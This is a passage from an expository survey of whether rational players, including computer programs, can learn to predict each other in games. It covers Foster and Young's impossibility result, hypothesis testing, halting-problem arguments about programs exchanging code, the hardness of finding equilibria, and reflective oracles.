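It also concerns the players' forecasts of each other. An outsider may find their average behavior regular. In the fictitious play example, Row shows heads in 473 of the first 990 rounds, or 48%, and this share approaches one half as the game continues. Foster and Young note that in games like Matching Pennies, the long-run averages of fictitious play always match the mixed equilibrium. Yet the players' moves come in longer and longer runs, and their forecasts stay poor.

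An observer who knew both short-sighted players' payoffs and learning rules could predict their moves much better than they can. Since neither player is ever indifferent, the observer could calculate both moves on the first day, then each player's response to them, and so on for every later move. The players fail to predict each other because neither has this information.

How serious the failure is also depends on what counts as a good forecast. Foster and Young compare a player's forecast with what the opponent, given her private tastes, is about to do. *Belief Learning* describes a more lenient standard, under which a forecast only has to be as good as that of someone who knows how an opponent with any given tastes would play, but not which tastes this opponent has. Players can easily meet this standard if they are in an equilibrium of the larger game that includes all the possible tastes.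 Each player then chooses her moves with certainty, as in Harsanyi's purification, but they look random to her opponent. The players keep learning about each other's tastes, though never enough to determine the next move. Under the lenient standard, Foster and Young's players may be forecasting as well as their information allows, but their theorem shows that this information never reveals the opponent's actual intentions.

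### Whether strictness is the cause

Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, identifies two assumptions behind the theorem: the players optimise exactly, and their unknown payoffs are spread over an interval. The result can fail if either assumption is dropped.

The effect of exact optimisation is easiest to see in fictitious play, because the way players respond to forecasts can be changed without changing how they make them. If a small change in a player's forecast changes their response only slightly, a forecast near 50% no longer leads to a long run of heads or tails. According to *Belief Learning*, fictitious play with approximate optimisation leads to approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game, both in each round and in the long-run averages. In Matching Pennies, each player then shows heads with probability close to one half in each round, so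 a forecast near one half is correct.

Foster and Young reached a more general result in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). Their players know nothing about each other's payoffs or strategies, even as probabilities, and are only almost rational. Young describes the procedure for each player:

1. Pick at random a model of the opponent, which says how likely the opponent is to take each action.
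2. Play a smoothed best response to this model.
3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/s, where s is a large number.
4. During a test, record the opponent's actions for s rounds. If their frequencies differ from the model by more than a small tolerance, pick a new model at random. Otherwise, keep the model.

Suppose a test lasts s = 100 rounds, the tolerance is 10 percentage points, and Row's model predicts that Col shows heads 80% of the time. If Col shows heads 50 times during a test, Row rejects the model. Eventually both players will happen to pick models that are close to correct given how the other is responding, and they will then usually keep those models for a long time.

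For any ε > 0, if s is large enough and the tolerance is small enough, the players are within ε of equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time. Being within ε of equilibrium means that neither player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Players whose best responses depend on the opponent also learn to predict the opponent to within ε.

Strict best responses would undermine this procedure in Matching Pennies. If Row's model predicted heads from Col with 51% probability, she would show heads in every round. Col's model would pass its test only if it predicted that Row almost always shows heads, but he would then always show tails, and Row's model would fail its test. With smoothed responses, both models can pass with predictions near 50%.

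These results support the stronger claim that strict rationality itself makes an agent harder to predict, but only for forecasts of probabilities. Even strictly rational players may be able to learn to predict each other if payoffs come from a finite list, because they can design their forecasts around that list. The failure in Foster and Young's theorem therefore comes from strict rationality and uncertainty about payoffs together. Young considers the uncertainty more important, because there is little evidence that people optimise exactly, while real players do not know each other's payoffs precisely.

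Relaxing strict rationality does not always avoid Nachbar's result, which still holds if players randomise and only approximately optimise, as long as their responses must come close enough to the optimum. Hypothesis testing avoids the result because its players are not Bayesian. They sometimes abandon their model and choose a new one at random.

### Learning rules that ignore the opponent's payoffs

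In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found another limit, which also applies to players who are not strictly rational. They called a learning process uncoupled if no player's behavior depends directly on another player's payoffs. Their paper *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* shows that no uncoupled process with a certain restriction on memory leads to equilibrium in every game.

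Young states a later version of the result, from 2006. Suppose each player's behavior depends only on the player's own payoffs and on what everyone did in the last s rounds. However the players use this information, there is some game in which their behavior does not settle on even an approximate equilibrium.

Hypothesis testing is also uncoupled, but a player has to remember the current model, which was chosen at random, as well as the last s rounds, so it is not a counterexample. It also doesn't settle down permanently, because even a good model occasionally fails a test. Young says there is a fine line between possible and impossible forms of learning.

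Players can come close to equilibrium without predicting each other. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) describes a method that uses neither the opponent's payoffs nor the opponent's actions. A player picks a mixed strategy at random, uses it for many rounds, and estimates how much more some other action would have earned. If the difference is too large, the player picks a new strategy at random. In any two-player game with finitely many actions, and with suitable settings, players who use this method stay as close to equilibrium as desired nearly all of the time.

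*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) adds to these methods. Its players test their beliefs and use smoothed best responses, but they may also experiment when dissatisfied with their payoffs, even if their beliefs have passed the test. This experimentation influences which equilibrium they reach in the long run.

### Games in which players want to be predicted

Nachbar required players to be able to predict every strategy they considered possible, including some that no rational opponent would use. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that this requirement is too strong, and requires only that players learn to predict the nearly optimal play that their own beliefs lead to.

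On a narrow road, the evil twin of a driver who always keeps left always keeps right. The two would collide at every meeting, harming the twin as much as the other driver. A rational driver who had learned to predict the other would not behave this way, so the other driver does not need to be able to learn this pattern. In Matching Pennies, however, Col benefits from being Row's evil twin. Norman calls such an opponent an evil genius.

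Norman shows that with this weaker requirement, Nachbar's problem disappears in many games where players want to coordinate. For example, suppose two players in a coordination game know that neither bases their choices on more than a certain number of past rounds, and they initially consider all such strategies equally likely. If that number is large enough, there are nearly optimal strategies of this kind that both players can learn to predict, and play approaches an approximate equilibrium. The players must know the limit on memory in advance, because otherwise an opponent whose play has looked familiar so far could do something new at any time.

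The problem remains in Matching Pennies and Rock Paper Scissors, at least for players who are not too patient. Norman notes that this agrees with Foster and Young's result about mixed equilibria. The two drivers can therefore learn from experience which side to use, but players of Matching Pennies with private payoffs may never learn to predict each other's next move.

Even when two players share a goal, learning depends on how the other player adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek give an example from their study of artificial agents, in which Alice chooses between two actions without knowing which of two partners she has. Both players can get 2 per round if she always chooses the action her partner prefers. If she ever chooses the other one, the partner switches permanently to a safe action that gives her only 1 per round. Her first move may therefore limit her to 1 per round before she has learned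 anything about her partner. Her best strategy is to choose an action at random and keep to it, for an expected average of 1.5 per round.

Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem covers more forgiving partners, with whom Alice's early mistakes do no permanent harm. If she commits to any one action, she eventually gets the same average payoff from it, whatever she did before. Even so, in some games no learning algorithm can match the payoff of the best single action against every such partner. A partner can keep taking longer to respond, so Alice never finds out what an action would earn in the long run. A partner using fictitious play can cause a milder delay. After seeing Alice choose one action 1,000 times, it may not respond to a change until she has chosen the other more than 1,000 times. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt rationally toward the shared goal, which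 would exclude a partner that delays for no reason.

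## Programs that try to predict each other

Foster and Young's players had to infer each other's plans from past moves. Computer programs could exchange their code instead. A program that has its opponent's code can run a copy to see what the opponent will do. This method works against many programs, but no program can rely on it against all of them, and two programs playing Matching Pennies cannot both succeed with it.

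### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that captures what it means to calculate by following rules. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine stops if it reaches a final state, and the tape then holds its output.

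Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, notes that researchers have proposed many other definitions of calculation, all of which have turned out to be equivalent. Many therefore accept Church's thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could write down as exact steps. A Turing machine also has unlimited time and memory, so if it can't solve a problem, no ordinary computer can.

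A machine's table is finite, so another machine can take it as input. A universal machine can read any other machine's table and simulate that machine step by step, much as a laptop runs whatever program its owner installs.

Some programs never stop, and we can't always tell which ones by running them. For example, a program might look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. If it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop.

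No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will stop. If a program H could, somebody could write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own code. D then runs forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When D's input is its own code, H's answer is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

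Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's code. Each cell shows whether the row's program stops when given the column's code as input. D does the opposite of the first program in the first column, the second program in the second column, and so on down the diagonal. D therefore differs from every program in the table, which contradicts the assumption that the table contains every program.

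The same argument applies to predicting players. Suppose a program F could read the code of any player of Matching Pennies and always finish with a correct forecast of heads or tails. Somebody could write a player that runs F on the player's own code and plays the opposite of F's forecast, so F would be wrong about that player. Rubinstein describes a single program that no opponent predicts correctly. It reads the opponent's code, works out what the opponent would predict after reading the program's code, and outputs something else. If the opponent's calculation never finishes, neither does the program's, but then the opponent has made no prediction.

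This program does what Scriven's contrapredictive agent does, but doesn't need a motive. Its existence proves that no program can predict every other program, but doesn't show whether rational players are among the unpredictable ones.

### Exchanging code before Matching Pennies

Each player in Matching Pennies has a reason to predict the other. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), Binmore considered players that are Turing machines and exchange their code before the game. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano work through this case for Matching Pennies. Each program has the other's code and unlimited computing power, and neither uses randomness.

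Suppose both programs predict each other perfectly and play a best response to that prediction. Neither is random, so each shows a definite side. Whichever sides they show, one program loses, even though it predicted the other's side and could have won by switching. This contradicts the assumption, so at least one program must fail to predict the other or fail to play a best response to its prediction.

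Two programs cannot predict each other by running each other. When Row's program runs a copy of Col's, that copy runs a copy of Row's, which runs another copy of Col's, and so on. Each copy waits for a result from the copy inside it, so none ever produces one.

Binmore concluded that a machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also playing the game. In this sense he accepted that "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal". An observer with both programs is better placed than the players, because the observer can run the programs and read off the moves if both stop.

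A more powerful machine would not remove the contradiction. A halting oracle is a device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program will stop. A player with this device could predict every ordinary program by asking whether it stops and running it only if the answer is yes. But a player that consults the oracle is not an ordinary program, so the oracle's answers don't cover it. If both players have the oracle, the same argument shows that neither can always predict the other. The reflective oracles mentioned earlier avoid the contradiction only by answering some questions at random.

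### What happens when a program never answers

A game requires every player to do something, so a program that never stops leaves the game incomplete. Rubinstein therefore gives each player a default action, which the player takes if its program never stops or outputs something that isn't one of the player's actions. He then asks whether a player can have a program that plays a best response to every opposing program.

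The answer depends on the game and on the default action. Suppose two self-driving cars meet on the narrow road, and a car keeps left if its program gives no answer. One car's program can run the other's and copy its choice. If the other program finishes, the two cars keep to the same side. If it never finishes, neither does the copying program, and both cars keep left. Two copying programs would run each other forever, so their cars would also keep left and pass safely. Rubinstein shows that such a program exists for each player in any two-player game in which the default actions are an equilibrium.

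In Matching Pennies, Row wins if the two coins match, and Col wins if they differ. No pair of default actions, which the players take if their programs never stop, is an equilibrium, but one player can still have a program that always wins. If both defaults are heads, Row's program can run Col's and copy its choice. If Col's program stops, Row matches it. If it doesn't, Row's program doesn't stop either, so both players show heads and Row wins again. If the defaults differ, Col can win every time by running Row's program and showing the opposite. An arbitrary rule about programs that never stop therefore determines which player can exploit the other.

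Luca Anderlini proved more generally in 1990 that no program plays a best response in every game against every opposing program. In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992), Canning found that rational play is possible if the games come from a natural class of solvable games and the opponents also use rational programs. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible for many other combinations of games and opponents, but each combination needs its own program. A designer who knows which games and opponents an agent will face may therefore be able to make it always respond rationally.

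### Strategies that no program can carry out

In the games above, the obstacle was that each program had to analyse the other. But a game can have a rational strategy that no program can follow even when there is no opposing program to analyse. Michael Rabin gave the first example in 1957, a game with three moves. The first player names a whole number i. The second player hears i and names a number j. The first player then names a number k. A fixed program prints an endless list of numbers, and the first player wins if the kth number on the list is i + j. Otherwise the second player wins.

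The list leaves out infinitely many numbers, so the second player can win whatever i is by choosing j so that i + j is not on the list. But Rabin chose the list so that any program that prints infinitely many different numbers must print at least one that is on it. A program that always found a winning j could be used to print i + j for every i in turn, giving infinitely many different numbers with none on the list. So the second player has a winning strategy, but no program can carry it out. An observer can still predict that an ideal second player will win.

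#### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In 1994, Vicki Knoblauch reported a similar result for the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, she described two strategies that a program can carry out. One has no best response, and the other has a best response but none that a program can carry out. Both results assume that players care only about their average payoff in the long run.

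In *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) give a simple strategy with no best response. Suppose Bob defects until Ann first defects, in round t. After that he defects in one round out of every t + 1 and cooperates in the others. With the payoffs used earlier, Ann can then average (4t + 1)/(t + 1), which is 2.5 if she first defects in round 1, 3.7 if she waits until round 9, and 3.97 if she waits until round 99. Waiting one more round always raises the average she can get, but if she waits forever she gets 0.

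Bob can use the halting problem to construct a strategy with a best response that no program can carry out. In a version close to Dargaj and Simonsen's, he numbers all programs and tests Ann in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The nth test depends on what program n does when given the number n as input. If it stops with output 0, Ann must cooperate in that round. If it stops with any other output, she must defect. If it never stops, either move is acceptable. Bob can't tell immediately which move is right, so he keeps running the programs a little further between rounds. He cooperates unless he discovers that Ann got an earlier test wrong, and then he defects forever.

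If Ann passes every test and defects in the other rounds, her average approaches 4, because the tests become rarer. If Bob ever catches a mistake, her average falls to at most 1. Her best response is therefore to pass every test.

No program can do this. If one could, we could use it to write another program that takes a number n, works out Ann's move in the nth test, and outputs 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. This program always stops, and it has a number, say k. Ann fails the kth test whatever she does, because if she cooperates, program k outputs 1 and she should have defected, and if she defects, it outputs 0 and she should have cooperated.

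In this example Bob gets 0 in almost every round, so a rational Bob would not use the strategy. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame (1996) removed this weakness for players who value earlier payoffs more than later ones. They were responding to earlier work that limited players to finite automata, programs with a fixed amount of memory. Every automaton has a best response that another automaton can play, but finding it may take a more powerful program. Nachbar and Zame asked whether Turing machines would avoid this mismatch. They found that in many games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some programs have no best response that any program can carry out. Dargaj and Simonsen point out that these strategies are also part of an equilibrium, in which one player follows a program and the other must do something that no program could.

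#### Which games have this problem

Dargaj and Simonsen worked out which two-player games have this problem when players care about long-run averages. A player faces it if and only if the opponent's choice can limit how much the player can get in a round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann can get 4 if Bob cooperates but at most 1 if he defects, so he can reward or punish her for what she did earlier. In Matching Pennies, Row can win whichever side Col shows, so she only has to run Col's program before each round and match its move, and Col cannot punish her for doing so. Running Col's program doesn't start the endless chain of copies, because a strategy in these repeated games takes only the past moves as input, not the opponent's code.

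Which game is harder therefore depends on the setting. In a single round, a predictor can work out a rational player's action in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the payoffs, but two programs that try to predict each other in Matching Pennies fail. When the games repeat forever and one player's program is fixed and known, the other player can always find a best response in Matching Pennies but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

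### Calculations that are possible but expensive

The results so far are about tasks that no program can do, however long it runs. A forecast can also fail because a calculation that is possible in principle takes too long. To predict equilibrium play, an analyst first has to find an equilibrium. One method for two-player games is to try every combination of actions that the players might mix. This means trying about a million combinations if each player has 10 actions, and about 10³⁰ if each has 50.

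In 2009 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou published strong evidence that no method finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game. They proved that this is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, you are given one end of a path through an enormous network and must find another end. Another end must exist, just as every finite game must have an equilibrium, but the quickest way to find it may be to follow a path with more steps than any computer could take. Nobody had proved that a shortcut was impossible, but computer scientists generally doubted that one existed. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that the problem is equally hard with only two players.

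In a large game, an analyst may therefore know that an equilibrium exists without being able to find it. The result also gives a reason to doubt that the players will reach one. If some procedure led them to equilibrium quickly in every game, the analyst could imitate it and find the equilibrium just as quickly. The players' behaviour may still be predictable, since an analyst with a record of their play or a copy of their code might not need to find an equilibrium. The hardness result also concerns the worst cases, and linear programmes solve even large two-player zero-sum games quickly.

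When a game has several equilibria, an analyst may want to know whether any of them has a particular property, or how many there are. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. They also showed that counting a game's equilibria is hard in a similar sense.

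#### Charging the players for thinking

The players may have to pay for calculation too. Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) describes a game in which you see a large odd number and are asked whether it is prime. You get $2 if you are right, lose $1,000 if you are wrong, and get $1 if you decline to answer. Standard game theory treats calculation as free, so a rational player would work out the answer however long the number is. If the calculation costs more than the extra dollar it can earn, a rational player declines. A predictor therefore has to know the player's cost of calculation as well as their preferences.

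Penalising randomness can even leave a game without an equilibrium. In Rock Paper Scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same choice, and 2 for using one that randomises. The game then has no equilibrium. A player who randomises could always do better by sticking to the best action in their mix, since its payoff before the penalty is at least as high and the penalty is smaller. If neither player randomises, at least one of them could do better by switching to a different action.

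A strictly rational player will give up randomising even if the penalty for it is only a millionth of a point, so an observer who relies on equilibrium can't make a forecast. If the players were slightly less strict and ignored gains that small, the usual mix would be stable again, and the observer could forecast the probability of each move.

Halpern and Pass show that the equilibrium can also disappear when randomising carries no penalty for the first 10,000 steps and calculation reduces a player's payoff only after that. A program that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times can produce only probabilities whose denominators are powers of two, such as 3/8 or 5/16, so it can come extremely close to one third but never reach it exactly. In this case, the players can still be in an approximate equilibrium.

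### Prediction with limited time

The impossibility proofs concern unlimited collections of programs, and for each predictor they need only one case where it fails, so they don't establish that typical programs are hard to predict. Rubinstein doubts that the absence of an always-rational program matters much for understanding limited reasoners. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, program size and the ability to calculate.

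An observer can always work out a program's action if the program has a time limit. Suppose each player's program has at most a million steps before the player must act, and a player shows heads if its program hasn't finished. The observer can run both programs for a million steps each and learn both moves with certainty. The players don't have time to run each other's programs this way, like Lewis and Richardson's equally fast computers, but a player with enough extra time could predict the other.

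Fortnow and Whang prove a version of this for repeated Matching Pennies. They consider programs that run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps before each move grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds so far. Without needing to see Col's code, Row's program goes through a list of all such programs. It calculates the move Col would make next using the first one and matches it. Whenever Row loses a round, her program moves on to the next one. Eventually it reaches either Col's real program or one that makes the same moves from then on, and Row never loses again.

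Row's program cannot run in polynomial time. If it did, Col could run it before every round and show the opposite side, and his own program would still run in polynomial time. So for each class of programs, some program with more time can predict every program in the class, but no program within the class can.

Extra time helps less in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Fortnow and Whang describe a polynomial-time strategy for Bob against which Ann could get an average payoff of 4, but no program she could use averages more than 2.5, however long it takes to run. Ann can easily predict Bob's next move by running his program on any history, but no program can work out in every case how his later moves will depend on what she does now. If the game had a known last round, she could in principle try every possible plan against his program and pick the best.

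Whether Ann can predict Bob depends on what she can see as well as how fast she can calculate. Fortnow and Whang describe simple automata that defect until the opponent plays a secret sequence of moves. If Bob is one of these and his sequence is 20 moves long, there are about a million possibilities, and Ann may have to play about a million rounds to find the right one. If she could read Bob's code, she would see the sequence immediately.

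A player with little computing power may still be able to hide its next move. Computers commonly use pseudorandom sequences, which a fixed rule generates from a short secret number. Halpern and Pass point out that such a sequence only has to look random to an opponent who does as much calculation as they are willing to do. Col could use one to play Matching Pennies, and Row could do no better than guess if her possible winnings didn't justify the calculation needed to work out the pattern. A designer who knew the secret number and the rule could still predict every move.

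## Reasoners able to model their equals

Two programs that exchange code before playing Matching Pennies cannot both correctly predict which side the other will show and play a best response to it. The contradiction arises because each program predicts a definite side. If they instead predict that each will show heads half the time, that forecast can remain true after both have reacted to it.

But this forecast leaves both players indifferent, so neither has a reason to show heads exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues solved this by letting the device that supplies the predictions also supply the randomness.

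### The oracle's two conditions

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and can consult the oracle themselves. Each question names a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the answers must meet two conditions:

1. If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
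2. If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer or choose between them at random, with any odds. It chooses again for each query, so a program that repeats a query may get a different answer.

The program M = 1 − O(M, 0.5) queries the oracle on whether M itself will output 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were less than 0.5, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, and x would be 1. If x were greater than 0.5, M would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 0, and x would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 0.5, which means the oracle answers with a fair coin flip and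 M outputs 1 half the time.

M is designed to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, like the program that refuted the halting predictor. It fails because the oracle predicts only a probability. Anyone with access to the oracle can find that probability as precisely as they like by changing p. For example, the oracle always answers 1 if p is 0.49 and always answers 0 if p is 0.51. But nobody can use the oracle to find out what M will output next, because the coin flip M receives is independent of all the others.

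The oracle must answer infinitely many questions, many of them about programs that react to its answers. Fallenstein and colleagues used a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent set of answers exists. Brouwer's theorem, which guaranteed a correct election forecast, requires people's reactions to change without jumps. Kakutani's theorem allows a jump as long as every intermediate value is possible at the point where it occurs. The oracle provides those values because it can randomise when the probability is exactly p.

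### How the oracle produces an equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, such as heads and tails. Let H and T be its expected utilities from heads and tails, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability (H − T + 1)/2, which is greater than one half exactly when heads is better. It then asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes. The agent asks only one question and doesn't run a copy of its opponent, so it always reaches a decision.

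Suppose a win in Matching Pennies is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and Col shows heads with probability q. Heads is then worth q to Row and tails 1 − q, so E outputs 1 with probability q. Row is in effect asking whether Col is more likely to show heads than tails, while Col, who wants the sides to differ, is asking whether Row is more likely to show tails than heads.

If q were greater than one half, Row would always show heads, so Col would always show tails and q would be 0. If q were less than one half, Row would always show tails, so Col would always show heads and q would be 1. So q must be one half, and the same reasoning applies to Row. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that agents that choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their questions meet the two conditions.

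This gives another explanation of why players randomise. Each player follows the oracle's recommendation, without rolling a die or trying to hide anything, and the recommendation is random only when both options are equally good.

A designer cannot remove the randomness by adding a rule to show heads whenever there is a tie. If Row always followed such a rule in Matching Pennies, Col would respond by showing tails, and the original contradiction would return. No program can follow the rule in every game, because it cannot learn from the oracle that two options are exactly tied. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that an optimal strategy without randomness always exists, but that programs with access to the oracle typically cannot carry it out.

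#### Which equilibrium

Every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. In Chicken, Ann in effect asks the oracle whether Bob is more likely to swerve than go straight, and Bob asks the same about her. One oracle answers yes to Ann and no to Bob, so she goes straight and he swerves, which makes both answers true. A second oracle gives the opposite answers, which are also true because Ann then swerves and Bob goes straight. A third oracle answers each of them by flipping a fair coin, which produces the mixed equilibrium.

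Ann's and Bob's programs are the same in all three cases. An observer who has read both programs and knows the payoffs can't tell who will swerve without knowing which oracle they are using. The choice of oracle works like a convention for drivers on a narrow road, and the players' rationality doesn't determine that choice.

The players must also use the same oracle. If Ann used the one that favours her and Bob used the one that favours him, each would expect the other to swerve, and they would crash.

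### Learning an unknown opponent's strategy

These agents know each other's programs. Bayesian players without that knowledge have to learn from past play, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees that they will succeed only if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore looked for a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

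Small sets of this kind are easy to find. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such set consists of every strategy that cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Some strategy in the set is a best response to any belief a player has about which of these strategies the opponent is using. This fails if the set also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

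Adding the missing best response to the set may not help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the other player's best response may then change to one that is also missing.

Leike and colleagues use the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with coin tosses and one particular reflective oracle. The set includes every strategy an ordinary program can carry out. Each player gives every strategy in the set some initial probability, such as more for shorter programs, and forecasts the opponent's moves with the resulting weighted average. An ordinary program can't calculate this average because it can't determine which of the other programs will ever produce a forecast. The oracle makes the calculation possible by supplying forecast probabilities even for programs that never stop. The player can then use the oracle to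 find which action is better, as Row did, so the player's best response is also in the set.

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) explains why an oracle that doesn't randomise would not be enough. The best predictor for programs with such an oracle needs a more powerful oracle, the best predictor for programs with that one needs a still more powerful one, and so on without end. Kusum also proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn a pattern that covers only part of a sequence. For example, if every second bit repeats the bit before it, the predictor learns to forecast the repeated bits, even if no program could generate the others.

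#### When the players know the game

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) contains the first full proof that these beliefs satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. In any known repeated game whose payoffs a program can calculate, strictly rational Bayesian players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even if they don't know each other's payoffs. The proof also doesn't require each player to know that the others are Bayesian, which Leike and colleagues had thought necessary.

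In Matching Pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up showing heads about half the time. Each then forecasts the other's probabilities almost perfectly but still can't tell which side the other will show next.

The players may behave quite differently at first. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a Bayesian whose opponent has mostly chosen rock in Rock Paper Scissors might naturally choose paper rather than follow the equilibrium strategy. An observer who knows only that both players are rational and have suitable beliefs can't tell how long this early phase will last.

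#### When they don't

If the players don't know what game they are playing, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian agents play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules or that they have an opponent. Row repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Col always shows heads. Row wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always showing heads. Col could win every round by showing the opposite of Row's pattern. Neither changes, because each initially thought it very likely that departing from its routine would bring a reward of zero forever. Their beliefs include the truth, but they never do anything that would reveal it. An observer who spotted the two routines could predict every move.

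Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933, avoids this trap. An agent that uses it repeats three steps:

1. Pick one hypothesis about the environment at random, with the probability that the agent currently gives it.
2. Act for a while as if that hypothesis were certainly true.
3. Update the probabilities of all the hypotheses using what happened.

The length of the second step depends on how much the agent cares about the future. For example, suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The next 22 rounds then carry just over 90% of the weight of all future rounds, so the agent might keep to one hypothesis for that long. These periods must cover a growing share of the total weight, so they get longer as the game goes on.

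Suppose Row gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that she can safely win every round by showing heads. With Thompson sampling, she acts on this hypothesis in about 1 in 100 periods, so she eventually discovers that it is true. But an agent isn't maximising its expected utility if it sometimes tries an action that it is 99% sure would be disastrous. An agent that explores by Thompson sampling is therefore not strictly rational.

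Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling with these beliefs, their play approaches equilibrium. For any ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The result covers any game that a program can simulate, provided each player has finitely many actions and possible observations. The game doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds, and the players may see different information. Wyeth and colleagues extend the proofs to games with more than two actions, in which each player may have a different set of actions.

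#### What it would take to build one

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can produce a series of estimates that approach the right answer, although we can't tell how close the current estimate is. The halting problem is also limit-computable. A program can output "runs forever" for another program and change that to "halts" if the other program stops. The output always ends up correct, but we may never know whether it will still change.

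Leike and colleagues construct an oracle in stages. Stage k gives rough answers to the first k questions and runs the programs those questions are about for k steps to check for contradictions. If the answers can't be extended to the next stage without a contradiction, the procedure goes back and tries others. It revises each stage only a finite number of times, so the answers eventually converge.

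Players with a deadline could therefore use approximate answers, but could not know how accurate those answers were. Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical.

### Comparison with Foster and Young

Foster and Young proved that strictly rational players with private payoffs can fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues proved that strictly rational players can succeed under different assumptions, so the two results are consistent.

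| | Foster and Young's players | Bayesian players with a reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible payoffs** | Any number within an interval | Any number that a program can calculate |
| **How players choose** | Strict best response | Strict best response |
| **What both can use** | The record of play | The record of play and one oracle |
| **Result** | At least one never learns to predict the other | Both learn, and play comes close to equilibrium |

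The numbers that programs can calculate fit in one endless list, because there are no more of them than there are programs. A number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being on this list. Foster and Young's theorem holds for almost all payoffs, so it can fail for payoffs on the list, and the later theorem concerns only those payoffs.

Restricting the payoffs to a list does not guarantee success. The player choosing between chips and a Coke was indifferent only if her forecast matched her tastes exactly, and a forecast based on past play might never match them exactly. Wyeth and colleagues argue that the oracle can produce an exact match. It sets the probabilities for programs that never stop, and these affect the weighted average that the players use as their forecast.

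Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply either. One of its conditions is that for every randomising strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the first might reasonably take. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that violates this condition. In round t, it queries the oracle for the likely action of program number t and does the opposite. Every deterministic program has a number, so the strategy is certain to differ from each one in at least one round.

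These results show that strict rationality alone doesn't prevent players from learning to predict each other's probabilities. But the players need to share an oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for real players. They suggest a shared oracle might be a reasonable model of people who share a culture, or of the parts of a single mind. Two strangers with private payoffs seem closer to Foster and Young's assumptions.

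### Rationality without unlimited calculation

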